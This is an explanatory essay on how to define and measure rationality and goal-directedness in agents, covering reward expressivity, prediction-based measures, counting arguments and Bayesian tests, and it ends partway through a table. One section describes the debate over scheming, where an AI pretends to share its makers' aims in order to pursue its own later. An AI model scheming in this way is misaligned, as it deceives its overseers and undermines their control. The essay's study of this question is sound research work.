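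Time raises the same difficulty. Shah argued in the discussion of convergent rationality that many sensible preferences depend on more than the present moment. For example, an athlete may badly want one Olympic medal and care much less about a second. Such preferences can depend only on the current state of the world if that state includes past medals, and it can include the time in the same way. David Krueger, who wrote the essay, objected that an agent never has access to the time itself, only to an impression of it. Shah answered that the athlete likewise has only an impression of whether they have won a medal.

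They did agree that one agent was less than rational. It always cares about the next five seconds and nothing later, so two seconds from now it will care about moments it does not care about now. But this agent, like the hyperbolic discounter, would be consistent if the description of each outcome included the time of the decision. Their verdict therefore depends on a judgement about which details an agent may reasonably care about.

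A stricter limit lets purposes depend only on the current state of the world, not on its history. Mr S. is then irrational, because if only his job and bank balance count, and he prefers more money in the same job, no utility function can justify paying $60 to end up back where he started. But the athlete's wish for a first medal fits this limit only if the state of the world includes a record of past medals. Shah thinks that utility functions over states of the world leave out things people care about, and that nothing guarantees an AI system would have one.

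### What a reward can express

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action taken and the state that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that a policy might produce. The rankings can leave some pairs uncompared. For each of the three, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

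One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and so four policies, of which the designer accepts three. For instance, a caretaker robot might pass through a kitchen and a hall every night and leave the lamp in each room on or off. Its owner is equally happy with any policy except leaving both lamps on. The robot's total reward is the sum of the rewards for what it does in each room. "Both off" and "only the hall lamp on" are equally good only if both actions in the hall earn the same reward. Likewise, "both off" and "only the kitchen lamp on" are equally good only if both actions in the kitchen earn the same reward. But then leaving both lamps on earns as much as the other three policies.

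The owner can get closer by requiring only that every acceptable policy score higher than the unacceptable one. If the reward subtracts one point for each lamp left on, the four policies score 0, −1, −1 and −2, which meets this requirement. But the three acceptable policies no longer score equally, so a robot that maximises this reward will always leave both lamps off.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes an even simpler failure. Suppose two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state that neither policy reaches. Someone may well prefer one of them. For example, a householder prefers a guard who would raise the alarm in a fire to one who wouldn't, even if no fire ever breaks out. But both policies produce the same rewards, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other.

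This limit therefore excludes some tasks. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that determine whether a task has a suitable reward in a given environment, and construct one if it does. A definition of purpose that anyone can check this way is much better than one that fits every behaviour.

However, the exclusions mostly concern sets and rankings of policies. A single policy that responds only to the current state is always optimal for some Markov reward. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. This is Shah's construction, except that the reward doesn't depend on earlier history. To exclude even one such policy, the purpose must depend only on the results of the agent's actions, not on the actions themselves. Constant rewards must also be ruled out, because they make every policy optimal.

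Using several Markov rewards at once can describe much of the behaviour that a single Markov reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that some combination of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. This makes behaviour easier to describe, but it also makes the existence of a description less informative.

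### Asking for a simple purpose

An observer can penalise complex purposes instead of banning some purposes outright. For example, azsantosk graded agents by the simplicity of their utility functions, and meant simplicity in the sense of low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. azsantosk wrote that if the utility function has to be very long, the actions have no good explanation and the agent is behaving somewhat randomly.

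Comparing description lengths deals with the tailor-made utility function. Ten answers decided by coin toss take ten bits to write down. A utility function that rewards exactly those answers has to contain them, so it usually takes at least ten bits too, and explains nothing that the list didn't. A ranking of five items takes just under 7 bits, because there are only 120 possible rankings, and it gives the answers for all ten pairs. The saving grows quickly with the number of items. Thirty items make 435 pairs, but about 108 bits are enough to identify any ranking of them.

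The comparison also helps answer the objection that, on azsantosk's view, caring about more things makes an agent less rational. That follows only if rationality depends solely on the length of the utility function.

A better measure is how many bits the purpose saves in describing the behaviour. Someone who ranks thirty items in an order with no pattern has a purpose 108 bits long, but it accounts for their answers to all 435 pairwise comparisons. Someone who ranks the items alphabetically has a purpose of only a few bits, which saves about a hundred bits more. Both save far more than someone who answers by tossing a coin, who saves nothing. If an animal cares about thirst as well as hunger, its purpose takes longer to describe, but including thirst still saves bits overall if it explains enough trips to the river. An agent with complex values can therefore count as rational on this measure,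 provided that those values account for a lot of its behaviour.

Requiring the purpose to be simple is not enough, because the simplest utility function is the constant one, and every behaviour is optimal under it. An observer who looked only for the shortest purpose that makes the behaviour optimal would choose it for every agent, and would have to call them all maximally rational. Even if constant functions are excluded, "one point per twitch" is a very short utility function that fits Shah's twitching robot perfectly, and "one point per action that starts with A" does the same for his second agent, so only the random table comes out as irrational.

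The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for a lifetime of choices, but it can easily exceed a saving of three bits over ten choices.

Later, azsantosk suggested separating what an agent wants from how well it acts. This raises a further difficulty, because the same actions can fit many combinations of purpose and error. But the constant utility function fails for a more basic reason, because an observer who knows it can predict nothing about what the agent will do.

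### Asking whether the purpose predicts

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare explaining a system by its purpose with explaining it by its mechanism. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics, or can treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Physics works better for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain the stone's curved path. Treating the system as an agent works better for a strong Go program, whose goal is just to win but whose inner workings are a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

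Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps what the system perceives directly to what it does. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some unknown rate of error. The observer begins by giving the two kinds of explanation equal odds, and then compares how probable each of them made the observed behaviour:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

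Each of the two probabilities is an average over many specific hypotheses. In the general theory, a device n bits long has weight 2^-n, so long rules contribute little to the average. An explanation tailored to the behaviour therefore gains nothing, because its initial weight is tiny.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals allowed were the four balloons. A device could respond only to the type of cell in front of it and its own last move, which still leaves about 10¹⁴ possible rules. The table gives each hypothesis's score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole sequence of moves. Lower is better, and giving all four directions an equal chance scores about 1.39 per move.

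| What the triangle did | Cost as device | Cost as agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

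In the second row, a difference of nearly 7 makes the agent explanation more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. The third row shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The blue balloon was so hard to reach that getting there outweighed thirty wasted steps. In the last row, both explanations did slightly worse than blind guessing, which would have scored 138.6.

In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. Explaining it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, while explaining it as a device scored 64.5, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.3, making it clearly the better one. Something can therefore change goals and still count as an agent, but each change adds a penalty, so an explanation with a new goal at every step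 gains nothing.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's starting assumptions, as the subtitle of Orseau and colleagues' paper, *A Relative Definition of Agency*, indicates. If the weights of device hypotheses also take computing time into account, agent hypotheses gain an unfair advantage, because the time they spend planning isn't counted. Everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, but somebody has to choose that correction.

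### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the contest with a score that measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing blindly.

Answering that requires knowing what a pursuer of the utility function would do, including one that isn't very good at it. For each level of average utility achievable in the environment, the method uses the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. When there is only one decision to make, the probability of an action under these policies is proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β represents competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost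 certain.

The score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the system best. With n available actions it is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln(probability the model gives to the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

and for a series of decisions the terms in square brackets add up.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model predicts this move with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A model that gives each direction equal probability averages ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest score possible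 with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, because consistently missing a target is no more likely to be an accident than consistently hitting it. They mention that one could give such agents a negative score instead.

The measure gives a constant utility function a score of zero. The score is the improvement on blind guessing, and when every outcome has the same value, the most random policy that achieves that value is blind guessing itself. Multiplying a utility function by two or adding ten to it doesn't change the score.

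The tailor-made utility function is harder to exclude. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore reveal little. They avoid the problem by scoring systems on variables that exclude the actions, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. So a test of prediction still needs either a limit on what purposes can refer to or a preference for simple ones.

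Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff along one edge, a goal in a corner and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent act randomly more often, its score fell towards zero, as it should. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured agents that pursued it perfectly. The score for the true goal fell, because doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies do well. But when they let an algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of only those squares predicted their behaviour better than their actual goal did.

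### How far the score depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think such difficulties rule out any claim of objectivity. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a margin. The behaviour may fit all of these goals, so somebody has to decide which ones to test.

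Rajcic and Søgaard also give cases in which MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness seems to go wrong. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse seeking cheese, so wandering can't be distinguished from seeking. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that the mouse's score is then 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. That is true but seems harmless, because the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence for or against it.

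Their example with two competing mice poses a more serious problem. If both move at once and only the first to arrive gets the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' method treats everything around the agent as a fixed environment, but another mouse can adapt to what the agent does. Tools from game theory can handle this interaction, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

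Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call their own probabilities subjective. But a score that depends on the observer's choices can still rule out some claims. Once an observer has fixed the possible goals and the variables they refer to, the random mouse scores 0 and the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69, so the observer can't claim that the random mouse is the more goal-directed of the two.

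An alternative is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Such a classifier could in principle distinguish Mr S. from the lover of pointless trades, as Grace's argument requires. But the researchers must supply examples that they already regard as goal-directed, so they still need some prior idea of what goal-directedness is.

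### Predictable by definition

Grading purposes by how well they predict affects azsantosk's forecasting claim. The MEG score is the average improvement in an observer's forecasts over blind guessing. If a rational agent is one with a high MEG score, then rational agents are predictable by definition, at least to an observer who knows the best-fitting purpose and the right value of β, and no experiment could show otherwise. The method of Orseau and colleagues is partly circular in the same way, because it classifies a system as an agent when the system is easier to predict from a goal than from a rule.

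The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can make the forecast in advance. When the utility function is unknown, the observer chooses one after seeing the behaviour, and the score measures how well it fits that same behaviour. A purpose fitted to Monday's actions may not predict Tuesday's. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score applies only to the situations used to measure it. Two policies that differ only in their first action can receive very different scores if that action takes them to different parts of the environment.

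The definition also doesn't imply that agents with low scores are hard to predict. The triangle that ran in circles had none of the four goals, yet the device explanation predicted its 25 moves with a total error of 18.0, compared with 34.7 for blind guessing. The twitching robot is even easier to predict. The forecasting claim is a comparison between rational and irrational agents, but the definition only establishes how predictable the rational ones are.

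## Counting the rational and irrational agents that fit the same actions

Counting irrational agents requires a fixed description of the options. The description is fixed for the five-item chooser because item A is the same item in every pair that includes it.

*Most Minds are Irrational*, a post by David Manheim, tries to make precise the intuition that rational agents are rare among possible minds. It counts the ways a chooser could pick between every pair of N items. There are N(N−1)/2 pairs and two possible answers for each, so there are 2^(N(N−1)/2) possible patterns of answers. A pattern is transitive only if it comes from a ranking of the items. There are N! rankings (N × (N−1) × … × 1), and each gives a different pattern because any two rankings disagree about at least one pair. The transitive share is therefore N! ÷ 2^(N(N−1)/2).

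| Items | Pairs | Patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million |

With three items, the only patterns that fit no ranking are the cycle A over B over C over A and its reverse. The share of patterns that fit a ranking falls quickly as items are added, because each new item multiplies the number of patterns by more than the number of rankings. A sixth item can go in any of six places in a ranking of five, which multiplies the number of rankings by 6. It also creates five new pairs, which multiplies the number of patterns by 32.

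The share falls even faster if the policy covers longer menus. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, count choice functions by multiplying the number of possible choices from each menu. Four items make six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions. Only 24 of them, about 0.1%, have a rationalising ordering. The share is 6 out of 24 for three items, about four in ten billion for five, and 6 in 10²⁶ for six. The number of rational choosers is still N!, because a ranking determines the choice from every menu.

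### Anything with a pattern is rare

Full consistency is rare in this count, and so are some looser kinds of order. Economists have proposed many rules for people whose choices are orderly but don't fit a single ranking. Under one such rule, status quo bias, the chooser keeps a default item unless the menu offers something from a set of acceptable replacements. Under another, limited attention, the chooser ranks everything but overlooks some items on a menu, and removing an overlooked item doesn't change what the chooser notices.

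In *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (2022), the same three researchers count how many choice functions each rule can explain. They treat two choice functions as the same if renaming the items turns one into the other, which reduces the 20,736 functions to 864. One of the 864 is fully rational. Status quo bias explains 6, and limited attention, the most permissive of the eight rules they count, explains 324.

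The share of choice functions that fit limited attention, 324 out of 864 for four items, becomes negligible as items are added. Giarlotta and colleagues prove this for thirteen models of choice. Their proof relies on the fact that a chooser who follows one of these models on a large set of items also follows it on any smaller set. Forty items, for example, can be divided into ten groups of four. If someone fills in the choice function at random, each group independently has a 37.5% chance of fitting limited attention. All ten groups must fit for the whole function to fit, and the chance of that is 0.375¹⁰, or about 1 in 18,000. The chance falls further with more items because there are more groups.

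So most choosers here are irrational mainly because most lists of answers have no pattern at all. Choosers who are orderly but irrational are also rare, so the count would equally support the claim that most choosers don't have limited attention.

### Counting after some choices are in

azsantosk's claim concerns the agents that fit a given set of actions. Manheim doesn't count those, but for five items the arithmetic is short enough to do from scratch.

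Suppose an observer has seen the chooser take A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Six of the ten answers are still unknown, so 2⁶ = 64 completions, or full patterns of answers, agree with the four choices. Only one of them is transitive, the ranking A, B, C, D, E. Although the four choices are consistent with each other, the irrational choosers that fit them outnumber the rational ones by 63 to 1.

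Other records give other ratios:

| Choices seen | Completions | Transitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| A over B, C over D | 256 | 30 | 11.7% |
| A over B, B over C | 256 | 20 | 7.8% |
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 128 | 20 | 15.6% |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Those four, plus A over C, B over D, C over E | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
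| All ten, in agreement with one ranking | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The two choices A over B and C over D have no item in common, so they don't change the share of patterns that fit a ranking. Together they leave a quarter of the rankings and a quarter of the patterns. The chain of four choices lowers the share because it eliminates 119 of the 120 rankings but only 960 of the 1,024 patterns. After that, each new choice that agrees with the remaining ranking halves the number of remaining patterns without eliminating the ranking.

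The claim fails for some sets of actions. Suppose an observer has seen A and B each beat C, D and E, and C and D each beat E. Only the pairs AB and CD remain, and all four ways of choosing between them give a ranking, so every chooser that fits the observed choices is rational.

But that depends on counting policies that cover only pairs. If the policies also cover longer menus, a chooser that has answered all ten pairs consistently could still choose anything from the other 16 menus. That leaves 3¹⁰ × 4⁵ × 5 = 302,330,880 completions, only one of which has a rationalising ordering. The same ten choices therefore leave either no irrational candidates or about 302 million, depending on whether the policies cover menus of three or more items. Real agents can face countless situations that nobody has seen them in, so azsantosk's claim is almost always true as a statement about numbers, but it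 would be true of almost any agent, however sensibly it had behaved.

### Records that show only how often

Often the observer sees only how frequently each option is chosen over another, either because one agent wavers or because the record lumps many people together. With three options, such a record consists of three probabilities, one per pair, so each possible record is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the consistent share is a volume. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives this volume as 0.75 for a standard called weak utility, which requires only that the choices made more than half the time form a ranking. This is the same three quarters as before, because the cube splits into eight equal smaller cubes, one for each pattern of majority choices, and six of those patterns are transitive. If the observer instead assumes that the record mixes different people who each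 meet a stricter standard, the volume is 0.67.

A group's combined choices can also look rational when nobody in the group is. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, return to the diner who switches from chicken to steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. Suppose half the customers behave like him and the other half switch from steak to chicken. The restaurant then sells as much chicken as steak with either menu. Its sales would be the same if half its customers always preferred chicken, half always preferred steak, and nobody liked frog's legs.

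A small change in the shares breaks the coincidence. If chicken gets 51% of the orders on both menus, at least 2% of the customers must be rational and prefer chicken. An irrational customer who orders chicken from the long menu orders steak from the short one. Only 49% of customers order steak from the short menu, so at least 2% must order chicken from both. More generally, Caliari and Petri prove that a wholly irrational population can make the same choices as a rational one only if the rational people's preferences are sufficiently uncorrelated.

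### Chess players and other programs

Manheim doesn't think the count of preference patterns describes real minds, because nobody's preferences are random. He would not believe someone who claimed to prefer an apple to $1,000,000, for example. He therefore considers a case with a definite goal, winning at chess.

Perfect play exists in chess, even though nobody can compute it. Manheim assumes that each position has one best move, or at most a few. He cites Claude Shannon's estimate that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each step of a 40-move game. If an agent is defined by its 40 moves and only one of the 30 moves is right at each step, then about one agent in 30⁴⁰ plays perfectly, or about 1 in 10⁵⁹, which Manheim rounds to 1 in 10⁶⁰.

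He then imagines a cruder player that can try to move any of its 16 pieces to any of the other 63 squares, and that concedes the game if the move is illegal. He puts the number of possible first moves at 7 × 10⁷⁵, but the correct number is 16 × 63 = 1,008. His figure matches 16⁶³, so he seems to have used an exponent instead of multiplying. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, since with 1,008 options and one best move at each of 40 turns, the share of perfect players is about 1 in 10¹²⁰.

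His assumption about best moves matters more. In game theory, a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and any move that preserves the best available result is optimal. A player with a queen against a bare king can usually win in dozens of ways. If half of Shannon's 30 moves were optimal at each step, the share of perfect players would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. That is still tiny, but it is more than 10⁴⁷ times Manheim's figure.

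The chess argument also changes the meaning of "rational" from azsantosk's definition, under which an agent's actions need only fit some goal, to success at a goal the observer has picked. The result then depends on which goal that is. Only 20 of the 1,008 possible first moves are legal for White, and the other 988 concede the game immediately, so 98% of these players play perfectly if the goal is to lose as fast as possible. Manheim recognizes this problem and replies that choosing a goal after the fact, to suit whatever a program does, is probably not what anyone means by pursuing a goal rationally.

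Requiring perfect play also ignores differences in skill among imperfect players. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on describing agents mathematically Manheim builds on, pointed out to him that a strong club player pursues the goal better than a weak one, though neither plays perfectly. Manheim expects that even by this looser standard, nearly all possible players do little to win. As an informal check, he cites a chess program that picks legal moves at random. It is rated 255 against other amateur programs and only occasionally beats some of the worst of them.

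For computer programs in general, if each program's purpose is tailored to its output, every program that eventually stops is rational. The rational share is then the share of programs that stop, which no algorithm can calculate. Manheim traces this result to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

### Sets of measure zero

The share of transitive patterns is above zero for any finite list of items, but it is zero for an infinite list. Suppose a chooser tosses a coin for every pair in an infinite list. Its chance of being transitive can't exceed its chance of being transitive on the first ten items, which is 1 in 10 million, or on the first hundred, which is far smaller. This limit approaches zero as more items are included, so the chance for the whole list is zero. Mathematicians say that the transitive patterns have measure zero.

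Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about AI systems in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes from step to step according to a rule. They write that the systems that act as optimisers of a fixed loss, a number the system works to minimise, have measure zero among all dynamical systems. They conclude that nobody should expect AI systems to act as optimisers "without considerable effort". They offer this as a reason to expect the inconsistent errors they measure, not as an experimental result.

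A set of measure zero can contain infinitely many points, as a line drawn across a page does even though it has no area. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the page, it has probability zero of landing exactly on the line, but measure zero doesn't guarantee this for darts thrown in other ways.

Near misses may still be common when a set has measure zero. A strip one millimetre either side of the line has a positive area, and a dart can easily land there. Likewise, a system that optimises a fixed loss except for a slight tremor in its actions would fall outside the set, but for most purposes it would be as good as an optimiser. A process that isn't random can also reach a target of measure zero. A marble released anywhere in a round bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, although a single point has no area.

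Hägele and colleagues also don't say which measure their claim uses, which matters because the space of all dynamical systems has no obvious equivalent of area. Under any measure, many other narrow classes of system are likely to have measure zero too, such as systems that repeat the same cycle of states forever. Hägele and colleagues add that we shouldn't expect it to be easier to train a system to be an optimiser than to train other properties into it. That seems a fair default, but it doesn't follow from the measure alone, because many of those other properties are just as rare.

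### From a count to a probability

To conclude that an agent is probably irrational because most of the agents that fit its actions are irrational, one has to assume that every agent counted was equally likely. Manheim admits that his results depend on this. He writes that his count allowed arbitrary lists of preferences, and that if he had counted only orderings, every agent would have been rational by definition. He wants to know about the agents that are likely or plausible, and he says his counts don't help with that.

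*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox as a warning, because it shows that there may be no neutral way to treat every possibility equally. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle with its corners on the edge. If a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

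- If both ends of the chord are random points on the circle, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
- If the chord crosses a radius at right angles, at a random point along it, the answer is 1/2, because the chord is long enough only when it crosses the inner half of the radius.
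- If the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must lie in a smaller circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

Each method gives equal weight to a different set of things. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies the sampling process.

One commenter replied that under nearly every reasonable way of weighting possible AI minds, only a tiny share have goals compatible with human welfare. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution regularly produces intelligent animals with legs. The author still thinks counts provide some evidence, but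 less the further they are from how people actually build AI systems.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a harsher comparison, with creationists who calculate that almost no possible protein works and conclude that proteins could not have arisen by chance. The calculation may be right, but natural selection doesn't sample proteins at random. Selection also acts on agents. A trader with Mr S.'s preferences would soon run out of money, and a company is unlikely to keep selling a chess program that makes illegal moves.

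### The dispute over neural networks

The longest debate about this step is over scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith described a counting argument for expecting it. Many different goals could lead a system to scheme and score well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme scores well only if its goals are fairly specific. So, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new.

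Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 of the problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so the number of functions that fit the training data has about 430 million digits. Almost all of them are useless at addition. The network learned to solve problems it had not seen, although the counting argument implies that it should have been useless too.

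Networks can fail in that way, though. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks got nearly everything right in training but less than 53% right on new examples, where guessing would have scored 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, even though many of the bad networks were close by in the space of possible settings.

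Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. It works for dice because people make them so that each side is equally likely to land up. Carlsmith told them he found a vaguer argument more compelling, which is that if a model could end up scheming in many ways, scheming deserves real weight unless there is some reason to think training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that this version would still have wrongly predicted that networks fail on new examples.

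The most interesting reply, in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, is that Belrose and Pope should count a network's settings instead of functions. Training picks settings, and many settings can produce the same function. A simple function tends to have more settings that produce it, because it leaves most of the network free to vary without affecting the output. Counting settings might therefore predict that networks do learn to add.

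For the five-item chooser, counting a machine's settings instead of its patterns of answers can raise the transitive share from 12% to 56%. Suppose the machine reads eleven random bits, with every setting equally likely. If the first bit is 0, it uses the other ten as its answers to the ten pairs. If the first bit is 1, it uses the next seven to select a ranking and ignores the last three. (Seven bits make 128 codes, so eight of the 120 rankings get two codes each.) The chooser is transitive in 1,144 of the 2,048 settings. Because of the ignored bits, each ranking has at least nine settings, while each intransitive pattern has only one.

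Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once they have different weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible values of its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the true value is close to 60%. The reply was to multiply the number of possibilities by the probability of each one. That is correct, but it is ordinary probability, and the disagreement is then about the weights, which counting alone doesn't determine.

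The commenter who raised the coin also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. Countless stranger policies would also have fitted the new training games, but the program learned to go for the coin, as intended. Although its first policy was wrong despite fitting everything it had seen, neither policy looks like a random draw from all those that fit.

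The argument for scheming and the measure-zero claim start from different sets of systems. Carlsmith's argument compares systems that already score well in training, whereas Hägele and colleagues' claim covers every possible dynamical system. Both can therefore hold, even though a schemer pursues a goal consistently over a long period and most dynamical systems pursue nothing. A commenter on Belrose and Pope makes much the same point, writing that counting does provide evidence against a network being able to deceive and plan, but that anyone discussing a powerful general AI has already assumed it has those abilities.

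### What a consistent record is evidence of

If equal weights for every pattern are arbitrary, an observer can instead assign weights to the ways a chooser might have come about and update them as the choices come in. Suppose the five-item chooser is equally likely to be a ranker, which picked one of the 120 rankings at random and follows it, or a coin-flipper, which tossed a coin for each of its ten answers. The observer updates the odds with Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two kinds of chooser would make the observed choices.

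| Choices seen | Probability if a ranker | Probability if a coin-flipper | Chance it is a ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Also B over C | 1/6 | 1/4 | 40% |
| Also C over D | 1/24 | 1/8 | 25% |
| Also D over E | 1/120 | 1/16 | 11.8% |
| Also A over C, B over D, C over E | 1/120 | 1/128 | 51.6% |
| All ten, in agreement with A, B, C, D, E | 1/120 | 1/1,024 | 89.5% |

The first four choices are consistent with each other, yet they favour the coin-flipper by 7.5 to 1. If a ranker takes A over B, then B is probably one of its less favoured items, so there is only a one in three chance that it will take B over C. A coin-flipper's choices are independent, so the chance is still one in two. Each further link in the chain is even less likely for a ranker.

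The evidence starts to favour the ranker when the observer asks about A and C, because a ranker must now take A, while a coin-flipper has an even chance of taking C. Each choice that matches what the earlier ones imply doubles the odds in favour of the ranker. Three such choices bring the odds back to slightly better than even, and after all ten choices they favour the ranker by 1,024 to 120. To test whether a chooser is rational, an observer should therefore ask about pairs for which its earlier choices imply how a ranker would answer.

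After the chain of four, the plain count gave a 1.6% chance that the chooser's full set of answers was transitive. Here the chance is about 13%, which combines the 11.8% chance that the chooser is a ranker with the small chance that it is a coin-flipper whose remaining answers happen to complete the ranking. The observer has seen the same choices in both cases, so the difference comes only from the starting weights.

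The starting odds matter less as the record grows. If only one chooser in a hundred were a ranker, ten consistent answers about five items would raise the chance that a chooser is a ranker to just 8%. But with ten items, a complete and consistent set of 45 answers is 9.7 million times as probable from a ranker as from a coin-flipper. Even if only one chooser in a million were a ranker, the chance would rise to about 91%. The factor of 9.7 million is the number of patterns divided by the number of rankings, which is the reciprocal of Manheim's share. The rarer transitive patterns are among all patterns, the less likely a chooser without a ranking is to produce one by luck.

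This only distinguishes the ranker from the coin-flipper, and there are other ways to be irrational. Someone who always chooses the second-cheapest wine will take the more expensive of two bottles, so their choices between pairs are perfectly transitive. If the order of prices is random, the ten consistent answers have the same probability, 1/120, as they do for a ranker with a random ranking. No number of choices between pairs could distinguish the two, but a single choice from three options could. If the ten answers put A above B and B above C, a ranker offered all three takes A, while the second-cheapest chooser takes B.

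## Why one set of actions fits many combinations of goal and error

An agent's actions depend on both its goal and its planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. A sound planner with one goal can produce the same actions as a faulty planner with another, so an observer who knows every choice the agent would ever make still can't tell whether it chooses well.

In the simplest case, an agent takes an apple and leaves a pear. Suppose it prefers either apples or pears. A planner specifies which fruit the agent takes under each preference, so there are four possible planners.

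| Planner | If it likes apples better | If it likes pears better |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Apple | Pear |
| Anti-rational | Pear | Apple |
| Always-apple | Apple | Apple |
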